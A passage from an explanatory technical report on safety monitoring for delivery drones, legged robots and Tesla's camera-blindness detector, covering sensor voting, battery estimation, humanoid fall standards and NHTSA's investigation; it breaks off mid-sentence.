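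For a yes-or-no question such as whether the drone has landed, the designer chooses how many sensors must agree. Suppose each sensor falsely indicates a landing on one flight in 1,000 and misses one in 100 real landings. If the sensors' errors are independent, the agreement rules compare as follows.

| Sensors that must indicate a landing | False landing in the air | Real landing missed |
|---|---|---|
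| Any one of three | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two of three | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| All three | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 in 100 |

The figures for two of three come from the three possible pairs of sensors. If p is the probability that a single sensor is wrong, a given pair is wrong together with probability p², so the total is about 3p². Requiring all three to agree makes a false landing detection least likely, but one broken switch could then leave the propellers turning on the ground, where they can injure someone who approaches. Requiring two of three keeps both false detections and missed landings rare.

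An earlier crash shows that the rule software uses to decide an aircraft has landed matters as much as the sensors. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes a 2019 accident in Manassas, Virginia, involving an experimental uncrewed aircraft with eight lift motors, built by Aurora Flight Sciences. The aircraft had squat switches to detect landing, but its software also treated a sudden change in acceleration as proof of a landing. In flight, vibration in the airframe exceeded the threshold for that change, so the software set the motors to idle and the aircraft dropped onto the runway.

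The Aurora aircraft also carried a radar altimeter, but the landing logic did not use it in that test. A rule that also required a low radar height would have prevented the shutdown, provided the altimeter was working. The engineers had set the vibration threshold from earlier measurements, but the vibration on this flight was stronger. The false detection occurred during an automatic landing, which they had ordered as a precaution after noticing lost data and abnormal motor speeds.

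### When every sensor is wrong together

The probabilities in the table hold only if the sensors fail independently. In a common-cause failure, one condition disables several components or makes them give wrong readings at the same time. Suppose a drone at 66 metres has two lidars and a barometer, and rain makes both lidars read zero. The middle of the three readings is then 0, so the vote discards the barometer's correct reading of 66.

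Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with a beta factor, the share of failures that strike all the redundant parts together. If p is the probability that one sensor gives a false landing and β is the beta factor, the probability of a false landing under the two-of-three rule is approximately

βp + 3[(1 − β)p]².

With p at one in 1,000 and β at 5%, the first term is 50 in a million and the second is 2.7 in a million. Including shared causes makes a false landing about 18 times as likely as the table shows. Adding sensors of the same kind would reduce only the second term. A sensor that works on a different principle, such as a switch or a barometer, reduces β.

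Different sensors can still share software. In Pendleton, the update was the common cause in both aircraft, whether or not rain set off the error. Amazon says that no single point of failure can make the MK30 lose control, and that a separate computer monitors the main flight-control program and can switch to a backup controller. This helps if the main controller is faulty, but if both computers use the same false height, both may calculate that the motors should stop.

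Amazon also tested the MK30 for light rain by running motors under water and spraying the aircraft from several angles. These tests show whether water damages the drone, but not necessarily whether falling drops alter its height readings, since a lidar can give wrong readings even when it is dry and undamaged.

NBC Connecticut's *Amazon resumes drone deliveries after two-month pause* reports that dust in Arizona could also make the altitude sensor on Amazon's drones give a false position relative to the ground. Amazon suspended deliveries in January 2025, changed the software and resumed after the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, approved the change. The company said the sensor had never caused a safety issue on its delivery flights. In a statement quoted in Chain Store Age's *Amazon resumes drone deliveries*, it said the December crashes were "not the primary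 reason" for the pause.

The later MK30 accidents in news reports were collisions rather than false landings. In October 2025, two drones hit the same crane in Arizona within minutes of each other. Another struck an internet cable in Waco, Texas, that November, and one hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, in February 2026. Gil (2026) reports in *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* that another hit a fibre-optic cable and a garage in Michigan during take-off on 20 November 2026. The FAA is investigating that crash.

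Like the Oregon crashes, however, the crane collisions involved two drones of the same design crashing in the same place within minutes of each other. FLYING reports that the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, took this as a sign of a systemic problem. When a fleet shares hardware and software, one drone's accident is evidence about all the others. An operator could prevent a second crash by automatically grounding the fleet within a few minutes of an unexplained first one.

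### Estimating what is left in the battery

A drone that runs out of battery in flight comes down wherever it is. In November 2023, an Amazon MK27-2 on a test flight in Pendleton delivered a package and began to climb. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 347993* (2023), a user-edited page that gives the NTSB's findings, reports that the drone registered low voltage and started an urgent landing, but the battery ran down before it reached the ground, and it crashed. Somebody had installed a battery without enough charge. Landing was a reasonable response, but it started too late. Checking the battery's charge before take-off could have prevented the crash.

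No sensor measures remaining charge directly. One way to estimate it is to start from a known level and subtract the current that flows out:

charge now = charge at start − (1/capacity) × ∫ current dt.

Charge here means the fraction of a full battery that remains. The method responds smoothly to changes in power, but its errors persist. If the software assumes that a battery is full when it is only 60% charged, every charge reading on that flight will be 40 percentage points too high. If the current sensor reads 3% low, the error after drawing 140 watt-hours (Wh) is about 4 Wh.

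Voltage provides an independent check because it falls as a battery empties. It also falls under load, by the current multiplied by the battery's internal resistance:

measured voltage = resting voltage − current × resistance.

The resting voltage of a six-cell lithium battery drops from about 25 volts when full to 21 when nearly empty. If its resistance is 0.02 ohms, the battery loses another half a volt at a cruising current of 25 amperes and one volt in a climb at 50 amperes. If ageing doubles the resistance, the climb lowers the voltage by two volts, half the difference between full and nearly empty. A simple voltage alarm could then sound while plenty of charge remained. The alarm might still matter, since the motors need enough voltage as well as enough energy.

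Battery monitors therefore often combine the two methods. They predict the charge by counting current, calculate the voltage that the battery should have at that charge and load, and correct the estimate with the residual:

new estimate = predicted charge + L × (measured voltage − predicted voltage).

This works like the momentum observer for robot arms, with L as the gain. The estimate relies mainly on the current count when L is small, and increasing L makes it follow the voltage more closely, including its noise. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain estimates, sets L according to how uncertain each source is.

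The capacity and resistance in these equations change as the battery ages. If the software uses an old, low value for resistance, the measured voltage will be lower than predicted, and the software will underestimate the charge. The drone may then turn back earlier than it needs to. An outdated capacity is more dangerous because the current count will include energy that the battery can no longer hold.

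An operator can estimate a battery's capacity by dividing the energy drawn during a flight by the change in charge, which is read from the resting voltage before and after. If a battery delivers 120 Wh while its charge falls from 95% to 20%, its capacity is 120 / 0.75 = 160 Wh. If the two readings were each off by three percentage points in opposite directions, the result would be 148 or 174 Wh. A flight that used only a small part of the charge would give a much less accurate estimate.

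Predicting how a battery will age is harder, because early wear may not reduce capacity. Severson, Attia and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation*, repeatedly charged and discharged 124 lithium iron phosphate cells until they had fallen to 80% of their nominal capacity. The cells lasted between about 150 and 2,300 cycles, depending largely on how fast they were charged. After the first 100 cycles, the median cell's capacity had risen by 0.2%, so capacity alone was little help in predicting when a cell would wear out.

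The voltage curves were more informative. Severson and colleagues measured how the shape of each cell's discharge curve changed between the 10th and 100th cycles and used this to predict how many cycles the cell would last. The best model had an average error of 9.1% on cells it had not been trained on, or about 90 cycles for a cell that lasts 1,000. A second model used only the first five cycles to sort cells into short-lived and long-lived groups, and it misclassified 4.9% of them.

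The laboratory experiment used only one type of cell and kept the surrounding temperature and discharge pattern constant. A delivery drone's battery is exposed to cold mornings, varying loads and days of storage, and may have a different chemistry. The 9.1% error may therefore not apply to drones, but the experiment does show that signs of future ageing can appear before any capacity loss.

### Choosing the turn-back point

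A drone must turn back while it still has enough energy to fly home, land and cope with a margin of error. If the flight home is straight and level, the energy it needs is

P × D / (v − w) + landing energy + margin,

where P is cruising power, D is the distance home, v is airspeed and w is the headwind. The drone reaches its turn-back point when the energy in the battery has fallen to this amount.

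Suppose a drone cruises at 54 kilometres per hour and uses 540 watts, or 10 Wh per kilometre in still air. If it is 4 kilometres from home, the flight back takes 40 Wh and landing takes 8. With the operator's margin of 12, the total is 60 Wh. That is 30% of a new 200 Wh battery, but 37.5% of one that has aged to 160 Wh.

If the operator leaves the turn-back threshold at 30%, an accurate gauge on the aged battery will trigger the return with 48 Wh left, just enough to fly home and land. If the gauge is still set to a capacity of 200 Wh, it will show 30% when the drone has used 140 Wh and has only 20 Wh left, so the drone will run out of power halfway home.

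Wind can use up the margin even when the battery estimate is right. A headwind of 18 kilometres per hour slows the drone to 36 kilometres per hour over the ground and raises the energy needed for the flight home from 40 to 60 Wh. With landing, the drone needs 68 Wh, which is 8 Wh more than the plan allowed, even with its margin. The software should therefore estimate the wind and update the turn-back point throughout the flight.

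The same numbers determine the maximum delivery distance. If take-off and delivery use no extra energy, the new battery allows a trip of 9 kilometres each way in still air, because 18 kilometres take 180 Wh and landing and margin take the other 20 Wh. The aged battery allows 7 kilometres each way. It has lost 20% of its capacity but 22% of its useful range, because landing and margin still take 20 Wh. An operator can therefore keep using old batteries safely by assigning them shorter trips.

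### Warn, return or land now

PX4 has three low-battery levels, set by default to 15%, 7% and 5%. By default, it only warns the operator. The operator can instead configure the drone to warn at the first level, return at the second and land immediately at the third.

A warning is useful only if the operator notices it and has time to act. The operator may be supervising several drones, or may have learned to ignore low-battery alarms because a worn battery sets them off in every climb.

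An automatic return avoids the wait for a person, but a fixed threshold can trigger it too late. On the 200 Wh battery in the example, 7% is 14 Wh. With 8 Wh set aside for landing, the remaining 6 Wh lets the drone fly only 600 metres. If the drone is below a set height, PX4's return mode first climbs to clear buildings, which shortens that distance. Newer versions of PX4 can also start a return when the estimated remaining flight time falls to the time needed to get home. This rule is better for a delivery drone, but it still depends on accurate estimates of charge and wind.

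Landing at once avoids the flight home, but the ground below may be a road, a lake or a crowd. Descending from 100 metres at 1.5 metres per second takes 67 seconds and, at 600 watts, uses 11 Wh. At the 5% level, the new battery has 10 Wh left, so the drone would run out about 10 metres above the ground, unless the operator had set the gauge to read 0% while the battery still held some charge. With 8 Wh left in the aged battery, it would run out at 28 metres.

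A higher landing threshold prevents this, but makes the drone land away from home more often, sometimes because of a false low reading. Letting the drone choose where to land reduces the danger. According to FLYING, the MK30 can make what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, in which it switches to vertical flight and scans for a clear spot. The drone that hit the cable in Waco landed this way with damaged propellers and injured nobody. The search takes time in the air, so the drone must begin it with enough energy to reject the first spot it finds and look for another. If a drone suddenly loses all power, it needs a fallback that works without its motors. According to DroneXL, the delivery company Zipline fits its drones with a parachute for this purpose.

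## Legged robots that fall when they are switched off

A robot that walks on two legs needs its motors to stay upright, so an emergency stop that cuts the power can make it fall. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, collected data on more than 160 humanoid models for a study group of the engineering society IEEE. The average robot stood 163 centimetres tall and weighed 66 kilograms. If a robot of that height topples without bending, its head hits the floor at nearly 7 metres per second, or about 25 kilometres per hour.

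### Why brakes are not enough

A humanoid goes limp and collapses when it loses power. Brakes like those on a factory arm would stop it from folding up, but Prather and Keller warn that engineers must assume that a locked pose is unstable, because the robot can still tip over.

Whether it tips depends largely on its speed. The capture point is the place on the ground where a robot must put its foot to come to rest. In a simple model that treats the robot's whole weight as a single point, this place lies ahead of that weight by

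distance = speed × √(height of the weight / g),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With the weight 0.9 metres above the ground, the square root is about 0.3 seconds. A robot walking at 1 metre per second must therefore get a foot 30 centimetres ahead of its weight. If the brakes lock when its front foot reaches only 15 centimetres ahead, it falls forwards. With the same reach, it would stay up only at speeds below about 0.5 metres per second.

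In China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027, the suggested top speed near people is the same 0.5 metres per second, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). Under the standards, a humanoid without a load should also walk steadily at 1 metre per second or more on flat ground, so one that meets them can move fast enough to fall if its joints lock.

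A runtime monitor can track the capture point and raise an alarm when it moves beyond the robot's reach. Prather and Keller point out that most such measures describe only the present moment. During fast movements, the monitor must also predict whether the next few steps will keep the robot upright.

Four-legged robots have a wider base and can usually stand with their joints locked. Without power or brakes, they drop onto whatever is underneath, and on stairs they may tumble. Boston Dynamics' software for its four-legged robot Spot therefore offers two emergency stops. One cuts motor power at once, and the other lets the robot settle on the ground before cutting power.

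### Sitting, kneeling and keeping away

Prather and Keller propose a scale for what a humanoid does after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power.

| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Power to all components goes off at once |
| 1 | Brakes absorb the robot's energy |
| 2 | The robot curls up, whatever its surroundings |
| 3 | The robot checks its surroundings, then plans and carries out a move to a safe state |
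| 3-1 | As level 3, with enough power held in reserve to finish the move if the main supply fails |
| 4 | The robot always moves so that a failure or power loss would not endanger anyone nearby |

The reserve can be small. If kneeling takes 2 seconds and 500 watts, it uses 1,000 joules, or about 0.3 watt-hours. It is harder to ensure that the reserve still reaches the joints when the main battery or its wiring has failed. Kneeling also needs working leg motors and balance sensors, so a fault in either may force the robot to use a lower level on the scale.

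Agility Robotics, the American maker of the humanoid Digit, added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell whenever it lost contact with the controller, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Agility then moved the controller on board and added a category 1 stop, in which the robot comes to rest before the power goes off. *Agility Robotics adds new capabilities to its humanoid robot* (Edwards, 2025) reported the new stop in April 2025, along with an emergency button on the robot. Agility still did not consider these measures enough to protect people nearby, and it kept every working Digit behind barriers.

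The company designed its next model, Digit 5, to work without barriers. When the robot detects a person, it moves out of the way, stops or sits down, as Tangermann (2026) describes in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. A supervisor can also stop it with a handheld pendant. Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, so there is no record yet of how well these measures work at customers' sites. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility's machines have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, but hours spent behind barriers are little evidence that the robots are safe around people.

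A robot that kneels to avoid falling on someone must finish kneeling before that person is within falling distance. Prather and Keller give the example of a safety zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, so that it cannot fall on anyone outside. For the average humanoid, that radius is 1.63 metres. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers another 3.2 metres during a two-second kneel, so the robot must detect them from at least 4.8 metres away to finish before they enter the zone. A slower, gentler kneel requires detecting the person from farther away.

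When a fall is unavoidable, the robot can still control how it lands. *SafeFall* (2025) trained a program that takes over when it predicts an unavoidable fall, and tested it on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The program reduced the peak contact force by about two-thirds, but its training rewarded the robot for protecting its own head, hands and other delicate parts, which may not protect a person standing next to it. To fall away from people, the robot would need a separate goal and a reliable way to detect them.

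### The standard still in draft

Most safety standards for robots assume that the machine is fixed to the floor or stands stably without power. ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover robots that need power to stay upright. Work on it began in July 2025 with a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), so publication would be due in about mid-2028. By June 2026 it was a committee draft, which national standards bodies review before a wider vote. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a planned European version.

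ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* will apply to any industrial robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether it has two legs, four legs or wheels. It covers only workplaces that prohibit or restrict public access. It does not cover robots in homes, exoskeletons, or robots that people ride or steer remotely. A second part will deal with complete installations.

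ISO has not published the detailed requirements. The chair of the working group told MIT Technology Review that the group was standardising the goal, which leaves manufacturers to choose how to reach it. One possibility is to give the robot a limited time to reach a safe state before its power goes off. Digit could then sit and another robot could kneel, but the power would still go off if the manoeuvre failed.

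It is hard to measure whether such a manoeuvre is reliable enough. Conventional functional safety counts dangerous failures per hour, as the performance levels for factory arms do. Prather and Keller argue that this measure does not suit balance, because a robot can fall without any component failing. A humanoid that recovers from 99% of pushes and receives ten pushes in an eight-hour day would fall, on average, once every 80 hours of operation. The hourly failure rate of its hardware would not include these falls, though few of them would hit anyone. The report therefore recommends standard tests, such as pushing the robot or making it carry loads over uneven ground, with a minimum score for each use.

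Other bodies are working on parts of the problem. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) reports a new international standard for testing walking robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry opened a consultation in December 2026 on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including one on mechanical safety.

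### Humanoid incidents in 2025 and 2026

Most of what is known about humanoid accidents comes from videos and statements by the companies involved. In July 2025, a Unitree H1 humanoid owned by the robot-fighting company REK thrashed while hanging from a stand. Its owner explained that the robot had been running a full-body control program with its feet off the ground. Without a floor to push against, the program's balance corrections had no useful effect and grew wilder. This was a distribution shift, and it could have happened with every part of the robot working.

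In December 2025, a Tesla Optimus at an event in Miami raised its hands to its head, as if removing a headset, and fell backwards. Many viewers concluded that a remote operator had taken off a headset without first putting the robot in a safe state. The video cannot prove this, but if the viewers were right, Optimus had the same weakness as the earlier Digit, which fell when it lost contact with its safety controller.

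Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, alleged in a lawsuit in November 2025 that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure rejected his allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

In March 2026, staff at a Haidilao hotpot restaurant in Cupertino, California, struggled to restrain a dancing humanoid robot that was scattering tableware. The chain said that the robot had not malfunctioned and that staff had moved it close to the table at a guest's request. A stop button within easy reach might have helped, but a fault detector would not have.

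### A robot that infers its own body plan

Some engineers have tried to make damaged robots carry on. In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), Bongard, Zykov and Lipson built a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. Its software started without knowing how the body parts fitted together, and worked this out in four steps:

1. The robot made an arbitrary movement and recorded how its body tilted.
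2. A program searched for body plans that would produce the same tilt in a physics simulation, and kept 15 candidates.
3. It looked for a new movement for which the candidates predicted very different results.
4. The robot made that movement, and the program used the new readings to improve the candidates.

The third step makes each movement informative. If one candidate plan has a leg attached at the side and another has it at the front, lifting that leg should tip the body sideways under the first plan and forwards under the second, so a single movement can rule out one of the plans.

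After 16 movements, the program used the best candidate to design a gait in simulation, and the real robot tried it. The program found the correct arrangement of parts in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 and 8 for two versions that chose movements at random.

Bongard and colleagues then removed the lower part of one leg. The robot's movements no longer produced the tilts that its self-model predicted, and this residual showed that something had changed. The program resumed its search, found a model with a shorter leg and designed a new gait for it. Recovery took few physical movements but a lot of computing, since each of the original runs had needed about 250,000 simulations.

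### A map of gaits prepared in advance

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues did most of the computing before their six-legged, 18-motor robot was damaged. Over about two weeks, a computer simulated 40 million gaits on an undamaged robot and sorted them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. It kept the fastest gait for each combination of foot contacts. The resulting map contained about 13,000 ways to walk, including many that hardly used one leg or another.

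After damage, the robot tries the gait with the best predicted speed and measures how fast it really moves. It then corrects its predictions for similar gaits. Ignoring measurement noise, the correction after the first trial is

new prediction = old prediction + similarity × (measured speed − predicted speed).

Similarity is 1 for the gait just tested and falls towards 0 for gaits that use the feet very differently. Suppose the map predicts 0.32 metres per second for a gait that relies on a broken leg, but the robot manages only 0.10, a shortfall of 0.22. The predicted speed of a gait with a similarity of 0.8 then drops from 0.31 to about 0.13, while that of a gait with a similarity of 0.1 drops only from 0.28 to about 0.26. The robot therefore tries the second gait next. In later trials, a statistical model called a Gaussian process combines all the measurements, and the selection slightly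 favours gaits whose speed is uncertain.

The search ends when the best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait. If the second gait reaches 0.24 metres per second and no remaining prediction exceeds 0.26, the robot stops searching, because 90% of 0.26 is 0.234.

Cully and colleagues tested five kinds of damage, including a leg without power, a shortened leg and two missing legs. The robot usually found a working gait in less than two minutes, after a few trials. The new gaits were three to seven times as fast as its standard gait was with the same damage. The method finds gaits that still work without identifying the broken part, whereas Bongard's robot could in principle have reported that one leg was too short.

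### Learning from video and training with faults

Later self-models use cameras. In *Teaching robots to build simulations of themselves* (2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson had a robot arm move in front of a camera and trained neural networks to predict the space its body would occupy at any set of joint angles. When damage changed the arm's shape, its image no longer matched the prediction, so the arm could detect the damage and update its model from a little more video. A walking robot usually cannot stay in view of a fixed camera, so in *Egocentric visual self-modeling* (2025), Hu, Chen and Lipson mounted the camera on a legged robot with 12 joints. The robot learned to predict its own motion from the camera's moving view.

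Many recent walking controllers skip the separate search. Engineers train them in simulation with random faults, so they learn to respond to a dead joint while walking. *AcL* (2025) trained several controllers for different joint faults and then combined their skills in one. In simulation, the combined controller could walk with up to four unpowered joints in one or two legs. The test on a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, covered only one or two faulty joints. The controller handled these and changed from a normal gait to a limp by itself.

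*LocoFormer* (2025) trained one controller on a wide variety of simulated robots and gave it a long memory of its recent movements. The controller then operated robots that were not in its training, and adapted to added weight and failed motors. In extreme cases, it used earlier falls to improve later attempts. Learning from falls is useful in a laboratory with a padded floor, but it is not safe for a 66-kilogram humanoid in a shop.

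Sensor faults need a different response, since the legs may still work. *VB-Com* (2025) gave a humanoid one walking policy that uses vision and a "blind" one that relies only on sensors inside the body. A monitor estimates how well each would perform and switches to the blind policy when the view of the terrain becomes misleading. Under the blind policy, the robot walks more slowly and may have to bump into an obstacle to detect it.

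### Whether a damaged robot should keep walking

When a robot compensates well for damage, its operators can fail to notice the damage. Suppose a four-legged robot loses the use of one leg and spreads its weight evenly over the other three. Each of those legs now carries a third more weight than before. If motor current rises in proportion, each motor in those legs produces 78% more heat, because heat is proportional to the square of the current. The robot may still deliver its parcels on time, so an operator who checks only delivery times will notice nothing until a second leg fails.

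The damage can also prevent the robot from stopping safely in an emergency. A kneeling routine designed for two working knees may make the robot fall over if one has failed. Designers should therefore not assume that a robot that has learned to limp can still stop safely, and its safety zone should be at least as wide as the distance it can fall.

Trial and error adds a more immediate danger, since each trial is an experiment with a damaged machine. In *Safety-aware robot damage recovery*, Papaspyros and colleagues (2016) noted that Cully and colleagues' method had no rule against harmful trials. They added limits on unsafe behaviour to the search and tested the new method on a simulated damaged humanoid that had to crawl. The robot made fewer unsafe attempts than with the original method and crawled faster within the safe limits. But the limits covered only what the simulation could represent,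 so they might not protect a passing child, since that danger depends on where the child is.

Supporters of adaptation can answer the first objection by having the robot report a fault as soon as it compensates for it. The robot often has the necessary information already. In the example above, the first gait was 0.22 metres per second slower than predicted, and the robot can send this difference, or residual, to its operator. The operator then knows that the machine needs an inspection, even if the message doesn't identify the broken leg.

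Limiting speed helps a robot with a weakened leg. Halving the walking speed halves the distance to the capture point, so the leg doesn't have to reach as far. A slow robot can still fall, so it should test new gaits only when nobody is within falling distance. If people are close and the robot can still sit down safely, it should sit and wait for help.

Given these precautions, adaptation is easiest to justify when the robot only has to move a short distance out of the way. A warehouse robot with a failed knee motor could limp along a cleared aisle to a repair bay, where a technician would decide whether it should keep working. On another planet, where nobody can repair the robot or be hurt by it, carrying on for months may be the better choice.

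Controllers trained to compensate for faults need an additional monitor, because they may change the robot's gait without explicitly diagnosing the fault. The monitor can compare each joint's commanded and actual movement, much as a factory arm compares predicted and measured momentum, and report a failed knee joint even if the robot hardly limps.

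## Tesla's system for detecting blinded cameras

When a car's sensor data is poor, the person in the driver's seat can take over, a fallback that most drones and walking robots lack. But the car must detect the problem early and alert the driver clearly. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes on public roads while the driver watches and stays ready to intervene. It relies only on cameras to sense the road ahead, and low sun, fog or dust can blind them. A runtime monitor, which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) calls the degradation detection system, is meant to detect this and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating crashes in which the warning came too late or not at all.

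### From radar to cameras alone

Teslas used to have a forward-facing radar as well as cameras. Radar measures the distance and speed of objects from their radio reflections, and glare, fog and dust have little effect on it. Tesla removed the radar in May 2021, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) says that Tesla developed the degradation detector when it began removing radar, and sent the detector to new and existing cars in a software update.

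Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, defended the decision in messages that Electrek published. He argued that cameras had become so good that radar "actually reduces signal/noise". A radar reflection from a bridge, for example, can look like an obstacle in the road, so a car that relies on both sensors may brake unnecessarily. In the same exchange, Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no such radar existed. Electrek, which openly criticizes Tesla on this subject, disputed that.

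FSD's degradation detector has to work largely from the cameras' own images. Without radar, it lacks an independent check like the one a barometer can provide for a drone's lidar. This exposes it to the weakness of self-diagnosis that Orf and colleagues describe, in which the same fault affects both the component and its monitor.

### The Arizona crash and the investigation

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla Model Y using FSD hit Johna Story, 71, at high speed on an Arizona highway and killed her. She had got out of her car to help direct traffic around drivers who had crashed after being blinded by low sun. TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* describes this as the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's driving automation. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case was settled on undisclosed terms.

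Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the degradation detector the next day. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update, although NHTSA does not say so. NHTSA later opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting and noted in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that many reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes.

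NHTSA opened its investigation of FSD in poor visibility on 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes in glare, fog or dust. The investigation covered 2.4 million cars. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the last stage before the agency closes an investigation or seeks a recall. By then it covered 3.2 million cars and NHTSA had counted nine crashes, including the fatal one in Arizona and another that caused an injury. The agency also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related.

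The suspected defect also changed. NHTSA's opening document of the same title (2024) described it as a failure "to react appropriately" to poor visibility. The 2026 documents describe it as the degradation detector's failure to recognise that the cameras are impaired and to warn the driver appropriately. The investigation is therefore now mainly about the detector, and only indirectly about how well FSD drives in fog.

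### What failed in the crashes

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, where the system again did not detect the impairment or warned the driver too late. In each of these crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

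Tesla told NHTSA that, by its own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. It would probably have made no difference to the other six. Even in those three, the update might not have prevented the crash, since a warning that comes half a second earlier may only reduce the speed of the impact. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency's concerns cover both the original detector and the updated one.

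The evidence that the detector failed in particular crashes is much stronger than any estimate of its failure rate, because nine crashes among millions of cars are too few to establish a rate. The nine crashes also don't show that FSD is more dangerous than a human driver in fog, because that comparison requires the number of miles each has driven in fog. The true number of crashes may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged.

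### How a camera can lose a car without noticing

Object-detection software typically lists the objects it finds in a camera image, with a confidence score for each. If it misses a car, the list has no entry for it, and so no low score to trigger an alarm. An empty list can mean either that the road is clear or that the camera is blinded.

Suppose a stopped car is 100 metres ahead in one out of 1,000 situations, and the software detects 99% of such cars in clear weather. When it detects nothing, the probability that a car is there drops to about one in 100,000. If glare cuts the detection rate to 20%, detecting nothing reduces the probability only to about one in 1,250. Software that still uses the clear-weather detection rate would therefore underestimate the probability by a factor of 80.

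A failure is easier to detect when the software loses a car it was already tracking. A car 60 metres ahead cannot vanish between two video frames, just as a drone's height cannot drop to zero between two readings. A monitor could therefore raise an alarm when a tracked car disappears without having turned off or passed behind something. But the software can't keep every lost object in its list for long, because some were false detections and the vehicle would brake for things that were never there. The monitor also can't catch the failure if the software never detected the car.

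A more reliable check is to measure how far the camera can see at the moment, whether or not there is an obstacle. Fog reduces the contrast between an object and its background according to

contrast = original contrast × e^(−3d/V),

where d is the distance to the object and V is the visibility, defined here as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, 20% of the contrast remains at 54 metres. If the software needs at least that much to detect a car, it will find none beyond 54 metres.

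The monitor can estimate this limit from things that are almost always present, such as lane markings. If the camera normally detects markings up to 120 metres ahead on a straight road but now detects them only up to 50 metres, its range has shortened, even if every nearby object still has a high confidence score. The monitor can then compare that range with the car's stopping distance.

Glare needs a different check because it may cover only part of the image. When the sun is low over the road, the lane ahead can be pure white while the roadsides stay sharp. A quality score averaged over the whole image could then remain high, so the monitor needs to check the area the car is about to drive into.

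### What NHTSA wants Tesla to measure

Tesla has not published how its detector works or how well it performs. In a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA made 24 requests, many for figures that would answer these questions. In particular, the agency asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla used to train and test each of two programs, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, and at what threshold each one triggers.

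It also asks for the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. A hypothetical test shows why all four are needed. In this test, 500 of 10,000 video clips show a dangerously impaired view and the other 9,500 show an adequate one. The detector gives each clip a score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold.

| Result | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.6 |
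|---|---|---|
| Impaired view, alarm (true positive) | 300 | 450 |
| Impaired view, no alarm (false negative) | 200 | 50 |
| Adequate view, alarm (false positive) | 19 | 475 |
| Adequate view, no alarm (true negative) | 9,481 | 9,025 |

With the lower threshold, the detector catches 90% of impaired views instead of 60%, but its false-alarm rate is 5% instead of 0.2%. Impaired views are rarer in normal driving than in this test, so a larger share of alarms on the road would be false.

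Even these counts are incomplete without times. Suppose that 180 of the 450 correct alarms come too late for the driver to act. The detector then gives a useful warning in only 270 of 500 cases, or 54%, although its score for accuracy is unchanged. NHTSA therefore asks Tesla for several intervals:

- from the moment an obscured area comes into view until the system recognises the problem
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or to disengage
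- from the first detection until the driver receives an alert
- from the alert until the system disengages

It also asks whether the car brakes, slows or steers at or before disengagement. Disengaging as soon as the alert sounds may leave nobody in control for a few seconds, but staying engaged means the car keeps driving with cameras the system has flagged as unreliable.

NHTSA also asks for the greatest distance at which the cameras can detect an object, and the greatest distance at which they can classify it, in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. Another request asks which kinds of poor visibility the system cannot recognise at all. Tesla can't answer that from the detector's alarms, because an unrecognised condition doesn't trigger one. It would need other information, such as crash recordings or data from test cars with radar or lidar.

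One of NHTSA's requests is for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. Electrek infers from the title that Tesla knew radar would have detected situations that cameras miss. That is possible, but the document is not public.

### A time budget at 30 metres per second

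The intervals matter because a car covers a lot of ground in each of them. At 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres per hour, the distance needed to avoid a stopped car is

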